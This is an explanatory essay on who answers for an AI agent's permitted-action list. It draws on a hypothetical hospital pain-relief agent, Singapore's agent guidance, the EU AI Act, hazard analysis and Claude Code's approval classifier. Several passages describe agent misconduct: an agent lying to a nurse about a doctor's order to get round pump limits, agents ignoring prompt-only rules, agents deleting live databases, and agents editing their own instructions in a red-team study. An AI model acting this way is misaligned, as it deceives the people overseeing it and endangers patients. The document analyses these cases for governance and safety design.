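# Accountability for the people who define an AI system's permitted actions

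## What does it mean for safety to rest on a list of permitted actions?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step. People keep many of these systems safe by limiting what they may do. A company may let an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks over several steps, usually by calling software tools) read its invoices but not pay them. A carmaker may let a car drive itself on motorways but not in towns. A system's permitted-action list consists of the actions it may take and any limits on their size, frequency or circumstances. Engineers and regulators also call this the system's action space, permissions or operating envelope. Somebody chooses what goes on the list, and a bad choice can injure people even when the system does only what the list allows. Accountability here concerns who must explain that choice and answer for the harm.

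The list takes different forms in different fields. For a software agent, it consists mainly of tools, which are functions the agent can call to read a file, send an email or make a payment, and the permissions on each. For a driverless car, it covers the manoeuvres the car can make and its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. For a trading algorithm, it specifies the products the algorithm may buy and sell and limits the size, price and number of its orders. For an autonomous weapon, the central entry is the target profile, a description such as a radar signature or vehicle type that the weapon matches against its sensor data before it attacks. Commanders may also limit where and for how long the weapon can operate.

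### Range of actions and autonomy

A system with a long list does not necessarily have a free hand. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that use agents, separates the range of actions an agent can take from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide for itself how to pursue a goal. Tools and permissions determine the range. Instructions and the amount of human involvement determine the autonomy. The guidance illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent that a company could set up in four ways:

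| | Smaller range of actions | Larger range of actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees the names of files, asks before reading one, cannot change files or use the web | Browses the web and changes files, but a person approves each step or the agent follows a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file it likes, cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes and tests code, and releases it without asking |

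Commercial products have separate controls for what an agent can do and when it must ask permission. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the manual page *Agent approvals & security* calls these the "sandbox mode" and the "approval policy". By default, Codex can write only within the current project folder and has no network access. A user can turn off every approval prompt and still restrict the agent to reading files. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also treats the two as separate, and gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which can do little however freely it works.

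Limits on an agent's autonomy and limits on its permitted actions sometimes overlap. A rule that a person must approve any payment above a certain sum reduces the agent's autonomy, but it also limits when the agent may pay. In its list of risks, IMDA counts skipping a required approval as an action outside the agent's permitted scope. It seems sensible to follow IMDA and treat an approval rule as part of the permitted-action list, since somebody had to decide where to require approval.

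An employee may be able to sign a contract and still need a manager's permission to do it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Its framework, written for use inside ExxonMobil, first assesses what an agent can do and then, as a separate decision, how much it may do unsupervised. Capability sets only the upper limit on the agent's permitted autonomy, which has five levels. At the third level, a person still supervises the agent's work. At the fourth, people set the goals and constraints in advance and do not approve individual steps. Zheng and colleagues argue that failures at this level come more often from errors of design or specification than from mistakes in execution. They do not support this with a count of incidents, but the reasoning holds up fairly well without one. Once nobody is watching the steps,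 most of the human decisions that could have prevented a harm are the ones people made beforehand, so the more autonomy an agent has, the more its safety depends on whoever wrote its list of permitted actions.

### Four ways in which harm can arise

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an agent to help manage pain relief for patients on a drip. The only actions the agent may take are reading charts, messaging a nurse, and raising or lowering the rate of a drug infusion by up to 10% at a time.

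Suppose a patient's breathing slows and the infusion has to stop. The agent cannot stop it because nobody put that action on the list. It can message a nurse, who may be busy with someone else, and keep cutting the rate by 10%. Those cuts never bring the rate to zero. Getting it below a tenth of its starting value takes 22 cuts, or an hour and three quarters at one cut every five minutes. A missing action is easy to overlook because a short list looks cautious.

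A permitted action can also cause harm by being too powerful. With some drugs, a single rise of 10% might be enough to hurt a frail patient, but repeated rises are the more likely problem. Ten rises of 10%, each calculated on the current rate, multiply the dose by about 2.6. If the 10% refers to the rate the doctor originally prescribed, ten rises only double it. The list does not specify which rate it means, and someone who approved "up to 10% at a time" may have pictured a single adjustment. A general limit on the number of steps would not necessarily help. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, cites a survey in which 68% of organisations using agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. That limit would still allow all ten rises. A ceiling on the total change, say 20% above the prescribed rate in any one day, would prevent such large increases.

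An action can be harmless in itself and still be wrong at the time. The chart shows a patient in severe pain, but the entry is three hours old, and a nurse has since given a separate dose by hand. The agent raises the infusion by 8%, which is within its limit and reasonable given what it could see. The list lacked a condition, such as one barring the agent from raising the rate based on a chart entry more than fifteen minutes old. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) counts the information an agent can reach as part of its scope, alongside its tools, because information constrains the agent as much as tools do. On that view, which records the agent may read and how recent they must be matter as much to the patient as the 10% limit does.

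Finally, the agent may act outside its list. For example, it might raise the rate by 40%, or find a password for the pump and change another patient's drip.

The people who set the list are responsible for the missing action and the over-powerful action, because the agent stayed within its limits and those limits were flawed. They are also responsible for the out-of-date chart if they could have foreseen the problem and written the condition, but they share that responsibility with whoever was supposed to keep the chart current. The developer of the underlying model may share it too, if a competent agent should have noticed the time on the entry. People who set a list can look for such failures in advance through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm.

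The people who set the list had ruled out a 40% rise, so if one happens, attention turns to whoever was meant to enforce the limit. In most agents, that job falls largely to the software around the model, which turns the model's output into actions and can hold an action back until a person approves it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends system-level controls for human approval wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction that exists only in its prompt. A hospital whose pump rejects any change above 10% has enforced its list, whereas one that merely told the agent in writing to stay below 10% is relying on the agent to comply.

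Even so, enforcement is not enough, because the people who set the list may have left a way around it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, describes an agent that uses an email it is allowed to send to persuade a person to take an action the agent may not take itself. The hospital agent could do this by falsely telling a nurse that the doctor has ordered a double dose. It would have used only its permission to send messages, and no check on the pump would catch it.

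Stein considers the list of permitted actions important even when the original fault lies in the model. Agents in commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and Stein attributes these incidents to the agents having tools for irreversible actions. Whether a model's tendency to misbehave causes damage does depend on the tools it can use. But this doesn't show that whoever permitted those tools chose badly, because removing a tool prevents the good done with it as well as the harm. Showing that the choice was bad requires showing that a narrower permission would have served the purpose, or that the purpose was not worth the risk.

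### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Tracing a harm to a person's choice does not yet hold that person to account. The most useful definition of accountability here comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) was writing about the institutions of the European Union and wanted a test narrow enough to establish whether an official was accountable at all. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, an auditor, a parliament, a superior or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

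This excludes several things that are often called accountability. Publishing the agent's list on the hospital's website is transparency, but no particular body has to read it or ask about it. Consulting the nurses about the 10% limit is participation, which happens before the decision and gives them no power to sanction anyone. Control is also different from accountability. A permitted-action list controls the agent, and a director's orders control the staff who write it, but neither requires anybody to justify what they did. Bovens does require that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Those consequences can be as informal as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can often expose a failure without having any power to punish it.

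Suppose a drug-safety committee chose the 10% limit. It is accountable if the hospital's board, a regulator or a court can make it explain why it set no ceiling on the total and gave the agent no way to stop the infusion, and can censure or fine somebody if the explanation is poor. Bovens regards accountability as happening after the fact, but adds that people who expect to be questioned adjust their conduct beforehand. Much of the value for safety comes from that adjustment, because a committee that expects the question has a reason to work out what ten rises do before a patient receives them.

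People are morally responsible for an action when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it, whether or not a forum asks them to explain it. A committee member who saw the problem with repeated rises and kept quiet deserves blame even if nobody ever asks. Conversely, the committee might explain itself fully and persuade the forum that the committee acted well. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, a company can owe compensation even if no one in it did anything blameworthy. These distinctions matter because some philosophers argue that autonomous systems create responsibility gaps, which are harms for which no person can fairly be blamed. Even if they are right, someone may still have to explain the list, and someone may still be liable.

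In a real hospital the choice would rarely belong to one committee. A supplier suggests 10%, a pharmacist agrees, an engineer types the figure into a settings file and a manager signs the form. Each contributed a small part, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to account, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual on their own contribution. Bovens finds the third hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt, except in small bodies such as cabinets. The fourth is the fairest morally, but the forum has to find out who did what.

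All four start from a single organisation, but agents usually involve more than one. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user asking an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent instead buying an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer, which built the agent on top of the model and put it to use, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let it spend money, and even the airline could have required a human to confirm the booking. Every party can arguably blame another. The white paper proposes that at least one person or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone has a reason to prevent it. It doesn't specify which one, and OpenAI, as a developer, has a stake in the answer.

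### What a list leaves open

The 10% limit is easy to examine because the action is narrow, but other permissions cover almost anything. IMDA says an agent with access to a computer and a browser can "take any action that a human can take" with them. In Codex, a single entry on the user's list can allow network access to one website or, if the entry is an asterisk, to every public address that no other rule blocks.

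Broad permissions are also popular. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser or a whole computer, made up 14.3% of the tools but belonged to packages with 45.4% of the downloads. Over the same period, the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. The trend is clear enough, but the exact percentages are uncertain because downloads measure installations rather than actions, download data were available for only about a fifth of the packages, and a language model classified the tools. Human experts agreed with its judgement of which tools were general-purpose 72% of the time.

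Broad permissions also undermine narrow ones. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with the right credentials. Removing the dedicated tool does not remove the access. Imagine that the hospital gives its agent a browser to look up drug interactions, and that the infusion pump has a control page on the internal network where a nurse's login is still active. The agent can now set any rate. The 10% limit is still on the list but no longer has any effect, and it becomes hard to name an action that the list rules out. A forum would do better to ask the committee why the agent needed a browser that could reach the pump than why it had permitted a 40% rise, because nobody had considered such a rise.

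Vehicle regulation has moved the same way. The first version of UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021, covered only keeping a car in its lane on highways at up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, an entry in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle rules. In June 2022, regulators adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022). In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for fully driverless vehicles, covering systems that handle all the steering, accelerating, braking and signalling. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that its manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The rules are not yet in force everywhere. Under one of the treaties involved, the United Nations (2026) received the draft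 regulation on 28 July and gave member countries six months to object. When a car may make any ordinary manoeuvre, checking each permitted manoeuvre achieves little, but regulators can still examine the conditions in which the car may drive and the standard its driving has to meet.

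## Who chooses what the system may do?

The hospital agent can raise a patient's infusion rate by 10% because at least four parties helped make that possible. A developer trained the model. The pump's manufacturer wrote a software function that changes the rate. The hospital, as deployer, connected that function to the agent and wrote the agent's instructions. A nurse switched the agent on for a particular patient. Each party could see and change only part of what they jointly permitted.

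### From the model to the bedside

The developer has little influence over the 10% figure but a lot over how the agent uses it. Training affects how readily the model repeats an action that seems to be working, and whether it detects that a chart entry is three hours old. The developer can test for these behaviors across thousands of tasks and retrain the model if they are bad, but the developer may never learn that somebody has connected the model to a pump.

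The tool maker is easy to overlook. Shavit and colleagues leave it out of their three main roles, whereas IMDA includes tool makers in its diagram of the supply chain. The pump manufacturer decides whether its software accepts any rate or only small changes, and whether an outside program can stop the pump. If outside programs cannot stop it, the hospital cannot add stopping to the agent's list of permitted actions. The function may be missing because an engineer who designed the pump's software years ago assumed that a nurse would be standing next to the pump.

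The hospital knows which drugs it uses, how many nurses work at night and how late staff tend to update the charts. It chooses which functions to connect, and it can set strict limits on a function that would otherwise allow too much. Shavit and colleagues expect that deployers will often know more about the field than the developer or even the user. But the hospital can't retrain the model, and it learns about the model's weaknesses mainly from the developer and from its own tests.

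The nurse knows the patient and can refuse a change or turn the agent off. But the nurse sees one proposed change at a time, with no sign of whether this model tends to keep raising a dose.

Companies often hold more than one of these roles. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that an outside firm builds on OpenAI's model. OpenAI is the developer, but it also runs the infrastructure and connects tools such as code execution, so it shares the deployer's role with the outside firm, which writes the assistant's instructions. Shavit and colleagues don't say how two companies in one role should split the work. They also expressly decline to allocate responsibility among their three roles, because they think it depends on the setting. If a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, more responsibility may fall on the doctor using it. If a company sells the same agent to the public for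 personal use, more may fall on the company. That was a reasonable position in 2023, when few organisations had much experience with agents.

### How organisations divide the work

The May 2026 version of Singapore's framework is more specific. In it, IMDA illustrates how a company might divide the tasks among its staff. Leaders (board members, executives and department heads) define what the company may use agents for and limit which data agents can access. Product teams work out the detailed design. Cybersecurity teams set baseline safeguards, and users follow the usage policies and report problems.

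In the hospital, this would mean that the board decides an agent may help with pain relief, and software staff on a product team decide on 10%, the number that matters most to the patient. That number depends on what a pharmacist knows, but IMDA's illustration has no separate place for a pharmacist. It is only an illustration, so a hospital could add one, but it would have to think of doing so itself.

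The division of responsibility differs between two of the companies in IMDA's case studies. At one of them, the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the purpose is appropriate and remains accountable for how staff use the system. A risk team advises on access rights, and a development unit configures the tools. The owner therefore answers for a system whose permissions someone else sets, which can work if the owner understands the settings well enough to defend them.

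Dayos, which sells automation software, decided what its agent may do by rating every type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The remaining 10%, which include security changes and "permission modifications", are off limits. Dayos can show these ratings to a forum that asks why the agent may do one thing and not another. The ratings still require judgement, since the line between granting an access request and modifying a permission must sometimes be unclear.

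IMDA also offers a rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they hold themselves. A nurse who may not change a prescription, for example, could not authorise an agent to change it. The rule is sensible, but it is hard to apply when one person creates an agent and another uses it. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten specialists in companies that were expanding their use of agents. Agents there usually ran with the access of whoever had created them. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, explained that a colleague with access to patient records could build and share an agent that gave all its users access to those records. Users could then exceed their own authority even though the creator had shared only access they already held. IMDA acknowledges that current login systems are poorly suited to agents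 that serve several people with different permissions.

Nobody decides to grant a permission like this. Low-code tools, which let people build software with little or no programming, have allowed staff at some companies to create thousands of agents, and the interviewees wanted an inventory of them before anything else. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common the problem is, and Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for managing it. Vogel (2026) offers some further support in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, which describes an exercise in which executives worked through a simulated crisis at an imaginary company. They found that its staff had assumed someone was overseeing the agents without assigning the job to anyone, and that its contracts with suppliers did not establish who would answer for an agent's mistakes. Vogel heads EqualAI,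 an organisation that promotes AI governance, and the company was invented to have weak governance, so the exercise illustrates the gap but is weak evidence of how common it is.

### What the law assigns

The EU's AI Act gives part of the choice to the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider need not have built the underlying model. For example, a firm that buys access to a model and sells hospitals an AI agent for pain relief is a provider, and a hospital that uses the agent is a deployer.

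The provider fixes the system's intended purpose, which is the intended use, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose helps determine whether the system counts as high-risk. If it does, the law imposes duties that include risk management, human oversight and registration in an EU database, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). An intended purpose is much less specific than a list of permitted actions. A provider could declare that its agent helps nurses adjust pain relief and leave the hospital to decide whether the adjustments are made in steps of 5% or 10%.

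Providers of general-purpose systems have an incentive to keep the purpose vague. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to remove that incentive. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but they would make it harder for a company to sell an agent for every purpose without being accountable for any of them.

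A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a hospital buys an agent that summarises charts and connects it to the infusion pumps. If the new use makes the system high-risk, the hospital has arguably become its provider by adding one entry to the agent's list of permitted actions. A ward manager might add that entry without realising that it had any legal effect.

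The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about the system's known limitations and failure modes. This would give the hospital some of the knowledge about the model that it lacks. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A deployer that ignores such a warning is arguably to blame for its own position, but it will also be setting limits on a system it understands poorly, which could harm patients who had no part in ignoring the warning.

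Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access those companies will give. Suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model.

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of its May 2026 draft, the European Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on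 how Article 25 works in practice.

German road law leaves some decisions about what a driverless car may do until the situation arises. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in areas that a state authority has approved, as long as each has a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving and authorise particular manoeuvres. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop safely. It then proposes manoeuvres that would let it continue and sends the supervisor data for assessing them. The supervisor may authorise a manoeuvre if the data allow a proper assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. Even with authorisation, the car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would put people at risk.

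The manufacturer's engineers determine which manoeuvres the car can propose, so a supervisor given poor options can do little more than leave the car where it is. But the supervisor knows about the lorry, which nobody could have known about when the engineers wrote the software. Such knowledge is the main reason to ask a person at the time. It helps only if the person actually judges the proposal, and the best published evidence on whether people do that comes from programming.

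### What people do when asked

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until recently, it asked users by default before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks.

The 97% figure doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of commands. The rejected plans are also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a plan for being slow or ugly rather than unsafe. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%,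 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that the requests were useless, since it was about to stop making them by default. Even so, a person who misses six dangerous commands in seven is not exercising much choice, and the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading.

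Many users had already stopped deciding case by case. By June 2026, about half of the people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that allowed some commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and that another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one permitting any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users who wrote such rules did choose in a sense, but few can have foreseen everything a Python program might do.

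This evidence doesn't apply directly to a German technical supervisor, who should see far fewer requests and whose job is to judge them. It is more relevant to the nurse, who may be approving the fiftieth request of the shift when the dangerous one arrives if the hospital agent asks for approval of every 10% change. The hospital would do better to ask the nurse to approve a plan for the night, including the highest dose the agent may reach, because the nurse would be asked only once, about something they can judge.

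### When a model decides

Anthropic's solution was to have a model approve actions instead. Since August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that decides whether to allow or block proposed actions) replaces most requests for the user's approval. The classifier blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the human testers had approved. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had approved 110 and refused six.

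Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to block an agent's actions. The classifier follows fixed instructions that Anthropic wrote, with three parts that customers can edit: which servers and services to trust, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to allow. The defaults include more than twenty rules for blocking actions, such as mass deletion of stored data and changes to the agent's own permissions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It first checks actions quickly, erring towards blocking, and then reasons at more length about any it has flagged.

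On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up" proposed changes to a shared project and the agent overwrites the project's history, the classifier may treat the request as permission for a step the user never considered.

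In auto mode, the developer in effect overrules the user. Claude Code ignores the user's broadest permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let commands bypass the classifier. An employer can also overrule the user, since administrators can impose auto mode or turn it off. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer depends on hand-compiled lists of permitted commands.

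Models can also draft a list of permitted actions. Claude Code has a command that searches a user's past sessions for safe actions that repeatedly triggered permission requests, and recommends a list of them to allow in future. Ant International, a payments company, has been testing a system that drafts whole procedures. As IMDA describes it, an employee states a goal in plain language, a model drafts the steps and constraints, and the employee revises and confirms them before the system turns them into code. In one example, the employee asks whether any outgoing connections look like a particular kind of cyberattack. The employee has no established procedure for checking this, so the model proposes one.

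An agent may write its own instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and largely unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The operating instructions were kept in text files that the agents could edit.

One way to identify who made a choice in these cases is to ask who could explain it to a forum. Anthropic can explain the rule against mass deletion, because its staff wrote it. If the classifier treats a particular company server as trusted, the person who added the server to the settings can explain why. Nobody chose the individual deletion that the classifier wrongly allows, but Anthropic chose to release a classifier whose miss rate it had measured, and an administrator may have chosen to rely on it for 550 people. Both decisions are open to challenge.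 Asking the user to explain the deletion makes little sense, because in auto mode the user never saw it.

The Ant International employee is in a different position, having read the procedure and agreed to it. Confirming a draft is a real choice if the person could have recognised a bad one. An employee who started without a procedure may not be able to do that. In that case, the people who built the drafting system and decided what it would check made more of the choice than the employee who confirmed the draft. Whoever set up the agents that could edit their own instructions permitted any rule the agents might write there, whether or not anyone read it.

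### The deployer or the developer

In *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr hopes that clearer rules will assign responsibility to "the actors best placed to manage risk". This seems right, though the developer and the deployer are each best placed to manage a different part of the risk.

The argument for letting the deployer choose is that it knows the setting. Whether a 10% rise is safe depends on the drug, the patient and the number of nurses on duty, and no developer could work that out for every hospital. Anthropic likewise cannot know which servers belong to a customer, so by default its classifier trusts only the project the user is working in, and it lets the customer list others. The deployer can also decide not to connect a tool, which is the most reliable limit available. IMDA holds the organisations that deploy agents accountable for what the agents do, and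 Elsayed and Jones report that regulators also tend to place responsibility on deployers rather than on the model's supplier. Their interviewees objected that a deployer can find it hard to oversee every agent and decision. That is a good reason for a deployer to run fewer agents, but it doesn't show that someone else should choose their permissions.

The developer has a claim to decide because it knows the model. It sees failures from many customers, and it can afford tests that a hospital can't, such as an experiment with a thousand paid participants. A safer default protects every customer who would never have opened the settings, which matters because many users accept whatever makes the permission requests stop. But a developer earns more when agents do more, and a rule for all customers will be too strict for some and too loose for others. Some customers will resist any limit, as the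 Pentagon did when Anthropic sought to restrict military uses of Claude.

Neither the hospital nor the developer can judge the risk of ten dose increases in a row alone, because the hospital doesn't know how likely the model is to make them and the developer doesn't know what they would do to a patient. It would be better for the deployer to choose the list of permitted actions and for the developer to owe it the test results, along with a few defaults that a customer has to remove deliberately. The AI Act's duty to disclose known failure modes would meet part of this need if developers could not exempt themselves with a warning. Disclosure would help a large hospital with its own engineers more than a small clinic, which may have nobody able to interpret the results. The clinic would be safer buying a finished system from a provider that has already set the limits and has to justify them.

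## How can the choice be checked before and after the system is put to use?

Once the hospital has drafted its list of permitted actions and the developer has handed over its test results, someone still has to check the list for mistakes before they affect a patient. Armed forces put new weapons through a legal review, and trading firms approve their algorithms before using them, but the methods most useful to a hospital come from safety engineering and medical device regulation.

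### Questioning each action

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to analyze hazards in aircraft and cars. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to apply it to the most capable AI systems. Older methods mainly identify parts that might break, whereas STPA also covers accidents in which every part works properly. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front during a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the software, as designed, switched to a missile in a better position, which was live.

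For the hospital agent, the analysts would begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient who stops breathing or one left in severe pain. They would then identify the hazards that could cause those losses, chiefly an infusion rate that is too high or too low for the patient. Next, they would draw a diagram showing who controls what and which information comes back. The doctor prescribes, the agent changes the pump's rate, and nurses record the patient's condition in the chart that the agent reads.

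For each action in the diagram, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if the agent does not take it, if the agent does take it, if the timing or order is wrong, or if the action lasts too long or stops too soon. Part of the result might look like this:

| Action | Not taken | Taken | Wrong time or order | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise the rate by up to 10%** | Patient in severe pain gets no relief | Earlier rises have already brought the dose to the patient's limit | Agent relies on an old chart entry, or acts before the last rise has taken effect | Higher rate continues after the pain has eased |
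| **Lower the rate by up to 10%** | Breathing slows and the dose stays the same | Cut is too small when the infusion has to stop | Cut comes after breathing has already slowed | Lower rate continues after severe pain returns |
| **Message a nurse** | Nobody learns that the patient is in danger | Message misstates the doctor's order | Message arrives too late to help | Not applicable |

Few permitted actions are unsafe in every situation, so the analysts have to state the circumstances in which each one becomes unsafe. Leveson and Thomas include previous actions among those circumstances, which is how the analysts find the compounding dose. The analysts then turn each unsafe action into a limit, in this case a ceiling on the total increase. With a ceiling of 20% above the prescribed rate, the agent could make one full 10% rise but not two, because two would compound to 21%.

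The question about timing reveals a gap in the hospital's list. The list needs a minimum interval between dose increases, because painkillers take time to work and an agent that checks the patient too soon may raise the dose again before the previous increase has taken effect.

The missing stop action is harder to find, because an action nobody has thought of has no row in the table. Leveson and Thomas say their four categories provably cover all the ways an action can be unsafe, but that doesn't mean the list of actions is complete. The gap should turn up earlier, when the analysts check whether the diagram gives each controller the actions it needs to meet its responsibilities. If the agent is responsible for preventing an overdose, it needs a way to stop the infusion. The analysts could also notice the gap when they fill in the row on lowering the rate, since no permitted cut would be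 large enough. A team that copied the hospital's list straight into the table could miss it.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe action even when a safeguard might stop it, because the safeguard may fail. The committee would therefore record a dangerous dose even if it expected a nurse to notice and step in. That seems wise on a busy ward, given how many dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved.

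Blocking an action can kill people even when everything works as intended. Thomas (2018) describes a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993, in a crosswind and on a wet runway. Its software blocked reverse thrust until sensors indicated that the plane was on the ground. One condition was a weight of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg. The plane touched down on one side first, and reverse thrust was unavailable for nine seconds, by which time it was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Airbus later reduced the threshold to 2 tons.

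### How much hazard analysis finds

Leveson and Thomas write that, in every comparison, STPA has found all the causes of accidents that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They teach and promote the method, so other people's results are more persuasive. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with two older methods, using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. One was failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list how each part or step could fail and how serious that would be. STPA was the most effective at identifying safety requirements but took the longest. This supports the claim about thoroughness and contradicts the one about cost, though students who have just learned a method may be slower than professionals.

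Massachusetts General Hospital used STPA when it introduced a form of radiotherapy in which staff make a new treatment plan during the session, based on a scan they have just taken. Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025), in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, identified 119 actions and 496 ways those actions could be unsafe. They set aside 257 that existing checks should catch and looked for ways to deal with the other 239. The causes they listed most often were staff forgetting something, rushing or lacking training. The hospital responded with measures such as special training and a second physicist's review after every session.

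Nobody knows whether this made patients safer. Treatments began during the analysis, so the team could not compare error rates before and after it. Foote and colleagues say that unsafe actions still occurred, but that staff were more aware of the risks and the consequences were smaller.

They also describe an earlier FMEA of the same radiotherapy system by another group. After a year of treatments, that group found that some of its concerns did not apply and that it had not predicted several failures that occurred. This suggests that a hospital should set a date to repeat its analysis using its own incident reports.

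The work also takes time. To cover 119 actions, the team in Massachusetts met for an hour a month for a year, and each member spent several more hours between meetings. An agent with a browser can take far more actions than anyone could list. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) limit their proposal to agents built for one task, because they think precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents are too difficult to write.

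### Tiers of permission and combinations of actions

Someone then has to turn the findings into rules that software can enforce. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. In the paper's example, an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital may read charts and compare medication lists by itself, and may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. It may never sign the discharge order or change a standing medication order.

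Doshi and colleagues add a category of required actions because an agent can also do harm by failing to act. They imagine an agent that can read a calendar, change events and send emails. Its user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. All three tools worked and each was reasonable to permit, but combining them caused the harm.

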